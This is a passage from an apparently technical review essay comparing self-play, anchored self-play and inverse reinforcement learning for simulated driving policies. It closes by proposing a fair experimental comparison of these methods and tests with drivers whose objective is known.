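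Researchers are trying to fix these weaknesses without human demonstrations. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that most remaining failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which a car keeps yielding or gets stuck. Their method returns to a moment before the failure and tries again from there with more cautious or more aggressive reward weights. If a retry succeeds without causing trouble for other vehicles, the policy learns to imitate it. This improved benchmark scores in all eight kinds of traffic with 1% of the original training budget.

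Self-play policies can also work from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) trained a policy on simple rendered scenes and then adapted only its perception to real images. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving benchmark, the policy scored 38.5, while versions of the same network trained on human trajectories scored 35.7 and 38.1.

### What an inferred objective could still add

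The best argument for IRL is that an anchor captures what drivers do but not how they make trade-offs. Suppose drivers in the recordings leave 1.5 metres when they pass a cyclist. On a narrower road, a policy has to choose between passing at 80 centimetres and waiting, and the anchor may contain no example of that choice. A reward that specified how much delay a driver accepts for an extra half metre would determine which to do. But IRL can't infer that trade-off from the recordings if every recorded road had plenty of room.

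Large-scale studies have shown only parts of this advantage. Google's route rewards apply to new trips across a whole road network, although they lost accuracy in other regions and ignored interactions between travellers. In interacting traffic, large experiments with learned rewards have mostly shown good imitation, which anchors and fine-tuning also provide. Researchers have not yet run the re-training tests that would show whether those rewards can be reused. Explanations of drivers' preferences come from much smaller studies, and those explanations changed with the modelling assumptions.

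Anchored self-play may also transfer better than this argument suggests. Cornelisse and colleagues cite recent work that used it to adapt a policy to a new city, using the city's road maps and the starting positions of its traffic. The simple reward for arriving safely applies in any city, and the anchor only has to be roughly right.

Reward conditioning could reduce the computation IRL needs. A conditioned policy π(a | o, c) has learned to drive under many sets of weights c, so a researcher could look for the c that makes a recorded driver's actions most probable, by maximising Σ log π(a | o, c) over the recording. One long training run would replace the inner loop. This method could recover weights only for the reward terms the designer had included, and some of those weights would stay undetermined. In the Tartu experiment, for example, cars with any off-road weight above 0.25 left the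 road equally often, so a researcher couldn't tell from their driving which of those weights they had.

### A fair head-to-head test

Cornelisse and colleagues compared their method with self-play alone and with imitation, but not with IRL. A fair comparison would give all the methods the same simulator, policy network, starting scenes, hand-written reward for arriving safely, and number of tuning attempts. One policy would use only that reward, another would add an anchor, and a third would add a reward learned adversarially with separate scores for each car, as in DecompGAIL. A fourth would start from scratch with the learned reward frozen. With 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of demonstrations and five random seeds for each setting, the comparison would require 50 runs. At 15 hours each, they would take 750 GPU-hours, plus the compute for the discriminators.

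The policies should then drive among partners that none of them trained with, including people in a driving simulator. If the anchored policy performed as well as the others in this test, IRL would have no advantage for building simulated traffic, at least in places like those in the recordings.

Testing the trade-offs requires drivers whose objective is known. Researchers could train demonstrators on a reward that balances speed, comfort and distance to other cars, and give each method recordings of their driving but not the reward. They could then halve the tyres' grip and retrain the demonstrators on the same reward to see how they drive on a slippery road. They would also retrain each method's policy on that road, keeping its anchor or learned reward unchanged. An anchor cloned from dry-road driving would favour dry-road following distances, so a policy trained on a learned reward that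 captured the trade-off should come closer to the demonstrators' new behaviour.
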